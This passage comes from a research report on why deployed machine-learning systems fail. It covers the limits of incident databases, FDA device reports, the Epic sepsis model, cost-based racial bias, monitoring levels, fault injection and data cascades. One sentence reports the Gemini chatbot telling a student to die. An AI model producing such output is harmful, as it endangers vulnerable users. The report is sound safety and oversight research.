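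The annotators had covered 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time, and assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each. Of all their labels, which also covered the systems' purposes and methods, 48.68% were "known" and 51.32% "potential". The first figure overstates how many causes were known, because outsiders nearly always know a system's purpose. The averages imply about 304 labels, about 49 of them for purposes. If all 49 were "known", only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were. The figure for causes alone was probably lower still, since outsiders can more easily learn how a system works than why it failed.

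When annotators use earlier incidents as a guide, one annotator's guess that data drift caused a translation failure also gives the next a reason to guess the same about another. A common label may therefore partly reflect repeated guesswork. Pittaras and McGregor ask annotators to link each label to a passage in the news report and explain their choice, so others can at least check the reasoning.

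Their scheme had no category for organisational causes, though they planned to add other perspectives later, so annotators could not record a deadline or a missing reviewer as a cause. By July 2026 the database had grown to 1,597 incidents, and its editors had added other classifications, including one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that records who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of these classifications to the whole database.

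Engineers inside a company can identify the causes of its failures with less guesswork than outsiders. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. Most were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with distributing the work across many computers. In a September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic attributed worse answers from its models to infrastructure faults, which suggests that such causes still matter. However, outage records include only the failures that somebody noticed. A crashed server is easier to notice than a slight drop in a model's accuracy, so Google's record probably understates the problems specific to machine learning.

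### Medical devices

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA, so its database does not depend on journalists. Researchers analysed 266 of these reports, dated January 2015 to October 2021, about 25 devices that use machine learning. Two researchers classified each report separately, then agreed on a single main cause, which was either the root cause the reporter had identified or the most significant factor leading to the event.

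Problems with the device's input data, such as scans that stopped halfway, accounted for 82% of the events. Faults inside the device, mostly wrong results from its algorithm, made up 11%, and problems with how people used the device made up 7%.

Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), so the risk of harm was about four times as high with use problems.

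Part of this difference may come from the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could have injured someone, even if it did not. A user's mistake with a device that works properly is not a malfunction, so manufacturers would have to report it only if the device may have contributed to a death or injury. Many harmless mistakes are therefore probably missing. If 57 of them were missing, and no harmless malfunctions were, the two risks would be equal. Device problems were so much more common that they still accounted for about three-quarters of the harmful events.

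The 82% figure also needs care, because one type of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events. Some of the harm it did had little to do with machine learning, as in three cases where a moving arm of the scanner struck a patient. The overall shares may reflect this type of machine more than medical AI in general.

Assigning one main cause to each event also tends to hide latent factors. In one fatal case, the user of an ultrasound device had replaced the manufacturer's imaging settings with their own. The scan then failed to show a faulty heart valve, which delayed treatment, although nobody knows how much the delay mattered. The settings were a latent factor, and an investigator would have needed to talk to people at the hospital to find out why the user had changed them and why nobody had checked.

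Later studies suggest the FDA's records are still sparse. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events, including 30 injuries and one death, but these concerned only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may be safe or rarely used, or their errors may have gone unrecognised.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* warns that the number of reports does not reliably measure risk. Of the 275 reports on one blood glucose monitor, 231 were labelled as malfunctions, but many of these described user errors, such as testing with an expired strip. The FDA's labels therefore do not reliably separate device faults from user errors. More detailed codes do not necessarily help. The scheme used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* has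 27 main categories of device problem, but one of them covers all software, from AI to ordinary programs.

### Silent failures

Some failures don't appear in any kind of record because nobody has noticed them. The mistyped field name in the invented hospital would cause such a failure, because the triage model would keep producing plausible scores without any lactate results.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, tried to measure how common such failures are. The dataset contains 36 real incidents, drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, companies' post-mortems and the press, and 14 composites based on anonymised company cases. Bajaj classified 19 of the 36 real incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitor raised an alert and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem weeks or months later. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure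 failures and 30 days for evaluation failures, in which the tests or monitoring were defective.

The 53% is at best a rough indication, for several reasons:

- Bajaj defines evaluation failures as silent, so the five in the sample were bound to count. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.
- The delays do not fit the definition. Bajaj classified eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures as silent, yet the median time to detection for all 13 was three days. At least two silent failures must therefore have come to light within three days, not weeks or months.
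- A second person labelled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but only about the type of failure, so nobody independently checked which incidents were silent.
- The sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was ordinary software and did not use machine learning.

A figure from inside the industry is lower. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. This only approximates the rate of silent failure, because an engineer may notice a problem within minutes. Even if both figures measured the same thing, public sources would probably give a higher one than internal sources, because when a monitor catches an error early, the company can often fix it before it does enough harm to reach a court or a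 newspaper. Neither percentage includes failures that nobody has discovered yet.

A missing alarm is often itself a latent factor. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a suitable monitor would have caught. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which was not the airline's policy. The wrong answer was the active failure, and the latent factor was that nothing checked the chatbot's answers against the policy before customers saw them.

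### What outsiders can see

Latent factors are hard to find in public records because most of them leave no trace outside the organisation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. A reporter could quote the message but not see which tests Google had run, how many people had reviewed them, or whether anyone had raised a concern. In the Tempe case, too, investigators needed Uber's internal records to investigate causes other than the operator's inattention.

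Bajaj's dataset illustrates this gap. One of its six classes covers operational failures, such as missing monitors, missing instructions for staff and alerts that reach the wrong team. Most of these are latent factors. Bajaj found no public incident with enough documentation for this class, so all six cases in the class are composites. Such problems may well be common, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests, but outsiders rarely have enough evidence to identify them as the main explanation for an incident.

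Companies might conceivably disclose conditions such as deadlines and staffing in their securities filings. Companies listed in the United States must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, therefore searched securities filings for incidents from the AI Incident Database. Of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to one of 21 listed companies. Many of the others involved private companies. For 798 incidents (57%), the database named no identifiable firm or the researchers could not match the named organisation with confidence. Nobody can examine a company's deadlines or staffing without knowing which company was involved.

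For each of the 307 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's filings over the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure they found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

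Only seven incidents (2.3%) therefore appeared in the filings in any specific way. That count is slightly uncertain because a second coder classified all three legal cases differently, and it could be as low as five. However, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents they had classified as undisclosed and found no disclosures they had missed.

The study does not show that companies concealed anything. Many incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents at the time. Most disclosures involved money or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes with an algorithm. Such a filing is a good source on a failure's cost, but not on the working conditions that preceded it.

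*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar result. It combined three incident databases and matched 1,901 incidents to companies with filings both before and after the incident. The companies themselves reported 33 of these incidents (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed even the general type of risk, either before or after the incident. Language models did most of the labelling, but their labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

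The two studies give different figures for general warnings because they count them differently. Chincholikar and Chawla accept a passage that mentions either the kind of technology or the kind of harm, and only 84 of the 278 incidents in that group had a passage that matched both. Allmendinger and colleagues use 24 specific types of risk. But both studies found that companies very rarely mention particular AI incidents in their filings.

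General warnings have become more common. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a warning is less useful for telling companies apart once nearly all of them give it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity, in which companies that warned of attacks were at first more likely to suffer one. After new official guidance in 2011, companies began warning of attacks whatever their actual exposure, and the link between warnings and attacks weakened.

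### The missing comparison group

Latent factors have the same problem as these warnings. As Young and colleagues objected, such factors are also present when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deployments end in accidents, and reviewers find deadline pressure in 18 of the 20. The table shows what those 18 cases would mean under four assumptions about the 980 uneventful deployments.

| Uneventful deployments with deadline pressure | Accident rate with pressure | Accident rate without pressure | Ratio |
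|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 9 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 0.25% | 33 |

If 90% of uneventful deployments also had deadline pressure, the pressure would not explain why these 20 went wrong and the others did not. If the share were 95%, accidents would be less common under pressure than without it. The reviewers' findings about the accidents are the same in all four rows, so they could not determine which row is true by studying only the accidents further.

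None of the incident collections described here includes deployments without incidents, so a cause that appears often in any of them could belong in any row. The collections also lack figures on how much people use each system. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched, but this may be only because these companies have more users and attract more reporters.

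Researchers could study a random sample of 100 of the 980 uneventful deployments, as epidemiologists do when they compare patients with healthy people. If 50 of the 100 had deadline pressure, the odds of deadline pressure would be 50 to 50 in the sample, compared with 18 to 2 among the accidents. Dividing 18/2 by 50/50 gives an odds ratio of 9, which is close to the ratio of accident rates in the third row because accidents are rare.

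Such a comparison can still mislead. New products may have both tighter deadlines and more undiscovered faults, which would make tight deadlines look more dangerous than they are. If managers give the tightest deadlines to their most experienced teams, tight deadlines will look safer than they are. Researchers therefore need to compare deployments of similar age and difficulty. If every developer is under pressure to release quickly, comparing developers cannot show what that pressure does, and researchers would have to look at a time or an industry in which the pressure was weaker.

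### Data that would settle the question

A useful dataset would include deployments whether or not they later failed. The developer or the customer would record the conditions at each release: which tests staff had skipped, how many people were on call, whether the deadline had moved, and who had the authority to stop the deployment. They would have to do this before knowing the outcome, because people who have just been through an accident may remember a deadline as more stressful than it seemed at the time. The dataset would also need a measure of use, such as patients scored or hours of operation.

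Many of the necessary documents may already exist inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues list the organisational records that investigators need, including design changes made after deployment, documented safeguards, registers of assumptions about risk, and procedures for approving and escalating decisions. They recommend keeping these alongside technical logs. For the comparison described above, companies would also have to keep them for uneventful deployments.

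Records of near misses would help show which defences work. In the FDA study, users intercepted a potentially harmful error, such as an overdose of insulin or radiation, in only 11 of the 266 events, whereas patients came to harm in 43. Users probably catch errors more often than this but seldom report the ones they catch. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to discuss how to build one, including which reports should be mandatory and which voluntary. But near misses cannot replace the sample of uneventful deployments, because a near miss is also a case in which something went wrong.

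The dataset would have to be large, since serious failures are rare. Chincholikar and Chawla had only seven disclosed incidents, and calculated that this gave them a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference in disclosure between severe and minor incidents. A study of deadlines or staffing would have the same problem unless several companies pooled their records.

Deliberately changing a condition would provide the most convincing evidence. A company could, for instance, require a second reviewer in a randomly chosen half of its teams and count failures and near misses in both halves. People who did not know which teams had a second reviewer would need to do the counting, because the extra reviewers might also notice more failures.

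A company could learn a good deal from its own alerts, even without an experiment. To judge the usual risk of guidance like the advice OpenAI's on-call staff gave on 27 June, one would need to know how many other runs staff had allowed to continue after similar alerts, and how many of those ended without harm.

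## Measurements of deployed models and what monitoring detects

Incident collections leave out patients for whom nothing went wrong, but a hospital that stores every score its model produces has records of them too. Researchers can use these records to calculate the model's errors as a share of all patients scored and to look for the data conditions that contributed to those errors. The best-documented example is Epic Systems' sepsis model.

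### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

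The model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results per 1,000 stays if a score of 6 or more triggers an alert. Some totals are off by one because of rounding.

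| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A patient without an alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, only slightly below the 6.6% for all patients.

About five of the 22 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have helped them. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one who had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the researchers' estimate that, if staff had re-examined patients at every alert, they would have had to check 109 to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

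Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed even more cases. The AUROC would still have been 0.63, because it takes all thresholds into account. Epic's more serious objection, which TechTarget reported, was that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, and that the researchers had ignored this step.

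Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team also used clinical criteria. Epic pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that reported an AUROC of 0.83, but that study also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. The hospitals differed too, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but a model can appear accurate when its users and developers test it against the same imperfect definition.

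### The suspension in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses had reported too many alerts. In their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the excess alerts to data drift, which they call dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so fever now often pointed to a different disease. One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts.

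*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts in the third week after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients. But if the only change had been the departure of healthier patients, none of whom had been causing alerts, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 out of 6,634). The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition was worse. Drift is a plausible explanation, but Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right, so their figures do not establish it. The nurses had extra work whether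 or not drift was the cause.

The hospital learned of the problem from nurses who noticed the false alerts, not from a monitor. People, rather than monitors, also reported many of the cloud-service incidents that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The missed cases raised no alarm. The validation study that revealed them was published in June 2021, though it covered patients from before the pandemic. A model that routinely misses two-thirds of cases may draw fewer complaints than one that suddenly alerts too often.

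### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions of the model on the same 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Depending on the site, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the first version's.

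For every 1,000 visits at Michigan, the second version produced about 25 correct alerts and 160 false ones, and missed about 16 cases. For every 1,000 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, it produced about 11 correct alerts and 40 false ones, and missed about 7 cases. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore create a latent factor on the first day without any visible fault in the software.

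Measured performance also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. The share of alerts that were correct falls from 14.5% to 4%. A purchasing committee will probably see the patient-level figures, but the prediction-level figures are closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

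### Did incomplete records cause the failure?

Santoro blames the first version's failure on late or unreadable records rather than on its inference. He adds that a clinician with the same records would have had the same compromised information.

The comparison of the two versions suggests that the first model's design was part of the problem. Both scored the same visits at the same hospitals from the same records, and the second version did much better. Hospitals had tuned that version to their own records, and it may have handled gaps in them better.

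Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic had advised that the second version's scores for these patients were unreliable, and the researchers removed them from the first version's results too, for consistency. The first version's AUROC was still as low as 0.65, even though the test excluded many of the patients with the least data in their records.

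There is better evidence that a different latent factor was involved: the model was partly detecting doctors' own suspicions. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. HealthITAnalytics describes University of Michigan research in which the model's accuracy fell to about 53% when it had only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert that depends on doctors' suspicions is least useful for the patients who need it most, those whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

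The first version of the Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Santoro is right about one part of the problem. The model's usefulness depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood, which is a condition of the organisation. The rule about missing blood counts applied to 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% at the other three sites. If we count these cases as missed, the second version's detection rate at Michigan drops from 60% to about 42%. This is very close to the invented triage model that had no lactate result.

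Researchers could test Santoro's claim directly by rerunning the old model on the 1,709 missed cases from 2018 and 2019, with each laboratory value entered at the time the sample was taken. If the model caught most of them, late data would be the main cause. None of these studies did this. For now, incomplete records look like a contributing factor, and a hospital that accepted his whole explanation might have spent its money on faster data entry and kept a poor model.

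### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the extra-care program that used healthcare costs as a measure of need. The researchers had both the program's scores and the patients' medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

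Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so there was little wrong with the scores when judged against costs. But among patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. If the program had ranked patients by illness, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

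The data were correct, the software ran as designed and the predictions of cost were accurate, so there was no active failure for a monitor to detect. Each low score for a sick patient could count as an active failure if the standard were health, but the developers had chosen cost, and that choice was the latent factor. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84%.

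Developers trained both models to predict targets that were easy to extract from administrative records, billing codes in one case and spending in the other. In each case, researchers found the problem by comparing the model's output with an outcome it had not been trained to predict.

### Three levels of monitoring

Staff can monitor a model's results, the data it receives, or the organisation that runs it.

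| Level | What staff measure | Usual delay | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and outcomes | Alert rate, share of alerts that are right, missed cases | Hours for the alert rate, weeks or months for accuracy | A badly chosen target, undiagnosed cases, outcomes that the alerts influence |
| Inputs and pipelines | Missing values, changed units or codes, unusual ranges | Minutes to days | Flaws present from the start, normal-looking values with a new meaning |
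| The organisation | Unresolved alerts, override rates, skipped reviews, age of data, near misses | May give warning before any failure | Ambiguous figures, conditions nobody asked about |

Outcomes are the closest of these measures to what patients care about, but evidence about them accumulates slowly. Suppose a model normally catches 60% of sepsis cases and drops to 50%. A hospital needs about 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Michigan Medicine had eight cases a day during the validation period, so it would need about 24 days, plus the time needed to confirm who had sepsis. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need eight months.

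The recorded outcome can also depend on the model's alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a doubtful alert can end up counted as correct. An untreated patient could not count as a missed case. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the second version was introduced, so the effect was probably small there. A hospital that monitors its own accuracy should make the same check.

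Input monitoring is faster because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. For example, an automatic count of empty fields could detect the engineer's mistyped lactate field name after twenty patients, probably within a few hours. If 60% of new patients normally have no lactate result, the chance that twenty in a row have none is about 1 in 27,000.

Changes of this kind are common in hospitals. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The model suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data management software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. When US insurers moved to a new set of diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% overnight, although the patients were the same.

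Input monitors compare today's data with a baseline, so they cannot detect a flaw in the baseline. For example, the Epic model's inputs included antibiotic orders from the beginning, and the cost program had always used spending. An input's meaning can also change while its range stays the same, as with fever in April 2020, which still ran from 38 to 41 degrees. In research cited in the supplement, the time a laboratory test was ordered mattered more to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone, the results may look normal while the model loses the information from that test that it relied on most.

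Some of these changes are easier for a person to notice. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital committee check input statistics after every software upgrade, and that clinicians report when a model's output stops matching their own judgement. They add that the committee must tell clinicians what it did with each report. Otherwise clinicians may well stop reporting, and the hospital would lose the kind of warning that alerted Michigan in 2020.

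The third level concerns conditions such as those behind the OpenAI and Minab cases. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes figures that an organisation could collect about its own oversight, including the average time a reviewer spends on a case, how often reviewers override the model or escalate a case, the rate of near-miss reports, and the share of seriously wrong outputs that someone corrects before they have an effect. One could add the age of each database entry, which would have shown that the Minab school's record was ten years old even if nobody knew it was wrong.

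The useful figure is how many alerts people closed without finding the cause. A count of all alerts would not have been enough at OpenAI, where staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the run continue.

### Leading indicators and Tripod-Delta

A lagging indicator, such as the number of injured patients, measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator is supposed to change before the harm happens. Around 1990, safety researchers at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, including Reason, built a system of leading indicators called Tripod-Delta for the oil company Shell.

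Tripod Delta, a method for measuring safety at industrial sites, builds on Reason's argument that a few general deficiencies lead to many particular errors. It uses eleven "general failure types", including poor design, poor maintenance, unworkable procedures, bad communication, inadequate training and incompatible goals, such as a production target that conflicts with a safety rule. Staff at a site regularly answer yes-or-no questions about each type. The questions cover things anyone can check, such as whether a particular tool was missing last week, rather than whether people feel the site is safe. Each type's score is its share of unfavourable answers. Managers then work on the two or three types with the worst scores and repeat the exercise some months later.

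Here is how four of the types might look for the triage model. The questions and scores are invented, and each score is the number of unfavourable answers out of ten.

| Failure type | Sample question | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Did anyone check the share of empty input fields last month? | 2 | 7 |
| Incompatible goals | Did an update go live before its tests were complete? | 3 | 4 |
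| Communication | Does the night shift know whom to call about an odd score? | 5 | 5 |
| Defences | Has anyone practised switching the model off this year? | 6 | 2 |

After March the hospital practised switching the model off, and the score for defences improved. By September maintenance had become the worst problem, perhaps because the engineer who used to check the inputs had left. No patient was harmed in either month, but the hospital still has a specific problem to fix.

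Such scores also partly answer the objection that investigators always find latent conditions after an accident. If the hospital has scored itself every six months, an investigator can see whether its maintenance was worse than usual before the accident or had been equally bad for years. If several hospitals answered the same questions, the investigator would also have a comparison group.

The method can miss problems that nobody thinks to ask about. Before 2019, for example, few hospitals would have thought to ask whether the training target was a good measure of need. Tripod-Delta also came from an industry whose equipment changes slowly, whereas a supplier can replace a model between two rounds of questions, so a hospital should probably repeat the relevant questions at every update.

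### Fault injection

Questionnaires record what staff believe about their defences. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest testing the defences directly by introducing faults into realistic workflows and observing whether the organisation detects each fault, limits its effects, tells the right people and recovers.

At the triage hospital, a test could go like this:

1. Engineers set up a copy of the system with dummy patients, so that no real patient depends on the result.
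2. They rename the lactate field without telling the staff who monitor the system.
3. They record how long it takes before a monitor raises an alert, before a person reads it, and before someone with the authority to do so switches the model off.
4. They restore the field and check whether anybody goes back to the patients who received wrong scores in the meantime.

The last two steps depend on the organisation as much as on the software. A monitor may raise an alert within an hour, but the alert may then go unread until Monday because its recipient is on holiday.

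Injected faults can also reveal common-cause failure, which is very hard to find by waiting for accidents. In the earlier calculation, one hidden factor made the input check, the nurse and the doctor each miss 40% of wrong scores. If testers sent 100 wrong scores through a hospital with that factor, about six would get past all three defences. If each defence instead missed 10% independently, the chance of even one score getting through would be about one in ten. At ten wrong scores a year, the hospital would need ten years to learn as much from its own errors.

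Planted errors can test reviewers in the same way, but the test needs many of them. A reviewer who finds all of 20 planted errors might still miss up to 14% of such errors, at the 95% confidence level. Planted errors should also resemble real ones. A nurse who catches an obvious error, such as a triage score of 1% for an unconscious patient, might still not question a score of 5% for a patient who is merely pale.

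Fault injection covers only the faults someone has imagined. Nobody at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have injected a bad training target, because the model already had one and everyone thought it was correct. Tests on dummy patients also lack the noise and hurry of a real emergency department. Tests on the live system would be more realistic, but they would put patients at risk if nobody noticed the fault.

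### False alarms, gaming and missing evidence

More monitoring produces more alarms. A hospital that checks 200 properties of its data every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, would average two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If five real problems occur in a year and the monitors catch them all, fewer than 1% of the alarms indicate a real problem, a much lower share than for the Epic model at Michigan. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden on the people who check alerts is likely to grow with the systems they monitor.

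Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert about a patient. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still wrong. It would make more sense for data monitors to alert staff immediately only about failures with a clear remedy, such as an empty field, and to collect the rest in a weekly summary, although a slow drift may then continue for another week.

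Measuring people's behaviour also changes it. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter reports that after the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose almost immediately to 2.8 times their previous level, and the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. Changes this fast are very unlikely to reflect a change in the patients themselves. Similarly, if a hospital rewarded managers for having few unresolved alerts, the number could fall because staff closed alerts without investigating them.

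Override rates are also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether a higher or lower rate is better. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that reviewers who approve nearly everything unchanged may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors can distinguish the two, and this measure is harder to game as long as reviewers do not know which cases are planted. Near-miss reports are also ambiguous. A rise may mean that the work has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report, so staff are likely to stop reporting if a manager promises to reduce the number.

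The most serious objection is that hardly anyone has shown that organisational indicators predict harm from machine learning systems. Kasneci and Kasneci wrote a perspective paper with no experiment, and describe their indicators as illustrative rather than universally validated. Tripod-Delta's long use in the oil industry is some reason to try the approach, but a drilling crew and a hospital's data team work under very different conditions. The case for the third level rests mostly on accidents, such as those in Tempe and at OpenAI, after which investigators or the company found organisational weaknesses.

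Testing whether the indicators predict injuries would take many hospitals and many years. Fault injection is a quicker but partial test. Fifty hospitals could score their failure types, and an outside team could then inject the same ten faults into a copy of each hospital's system. If the hospitals with poor scores took no longer than the others to detect the faults, there would be little reason to keep filling in the questionnaires. If they took longer, the indicators would predict slow detection, but researchers would still have to show that faster detection prevents injuries.

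## Interviews and surveys of the people who build and run the systems

Writing a questionnaire like Tripod-Delta's requires knowing what to ask, and the people who do the work are the most likely to know. They can describe conditions that don't appear in any log, such as a health worker having no reason to record data carefully, or a whole team having learned to ignore an alert.

### Data cascades

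Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020 for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). The interviewees were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa.

The researchers, all from Google, called the pattern they found a data cascade, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". These events leave technical debt, the later work of fixing what was done in a hurry. Typically a team collects or labels data badly and builds a model on them. The flawed data are a latent factor, and the team discovers the problem when the finished system gives wrong results, which are active failures.

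Of the 53 interviewees, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one cascade and 24 (45%) two or more. The researchers sorted the causes into four groups, and one person could report several.

| Cause | Interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical surroundings | 29 (55%) | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 23 (43%) | A writing tool's developers overlook students who write English differently |
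| Conflicting rewards | 17 (32%) | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 11 (21%) | Collaborators change a data format, and a robotics team loses four months of data |

Cascades in the first group took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. Teams had often collected their training data in controlled conditions. Once the system was in use, a drop of oil on an image could cause the model to detect cancer, and testing on additional clean images would not have revealed this.

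The 92% is the share of interviewees who had met at least one cascade, and the share of projects with a cascade could be much lower. If each interviewee had worked on five projects, and each project had an independent 40% chance of a cascade, about 92% of interviewees would have met at least one. The shares for each cause also depend on whom the researchers interviewed. Eight of the 14 people working in Africa reported conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. American teams mostly used existing data such as satellite images, while most teams in Africa and India had to ask nurses, farmers or patrollers to collect data on top of their usual work.

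### A model that predicted poaching

One interviewee in India had helped build a model to predict where poachers would strike. The developers did not know that most of the poaching attacks were missing from the model's data. The usual test could not have revealed this, because it measures how well a model predicts records held back from the same dataset. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that a model can fit a narrow set of records perfectly and still fail outside it.

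After deployment, the patrollers told the developers that the predicted locations were wrong. The two groups began working together closely enough to discover the missing attacks only after that. There were already too few patrollers, so sending them to the wrong places could have left other areas open to poachers.

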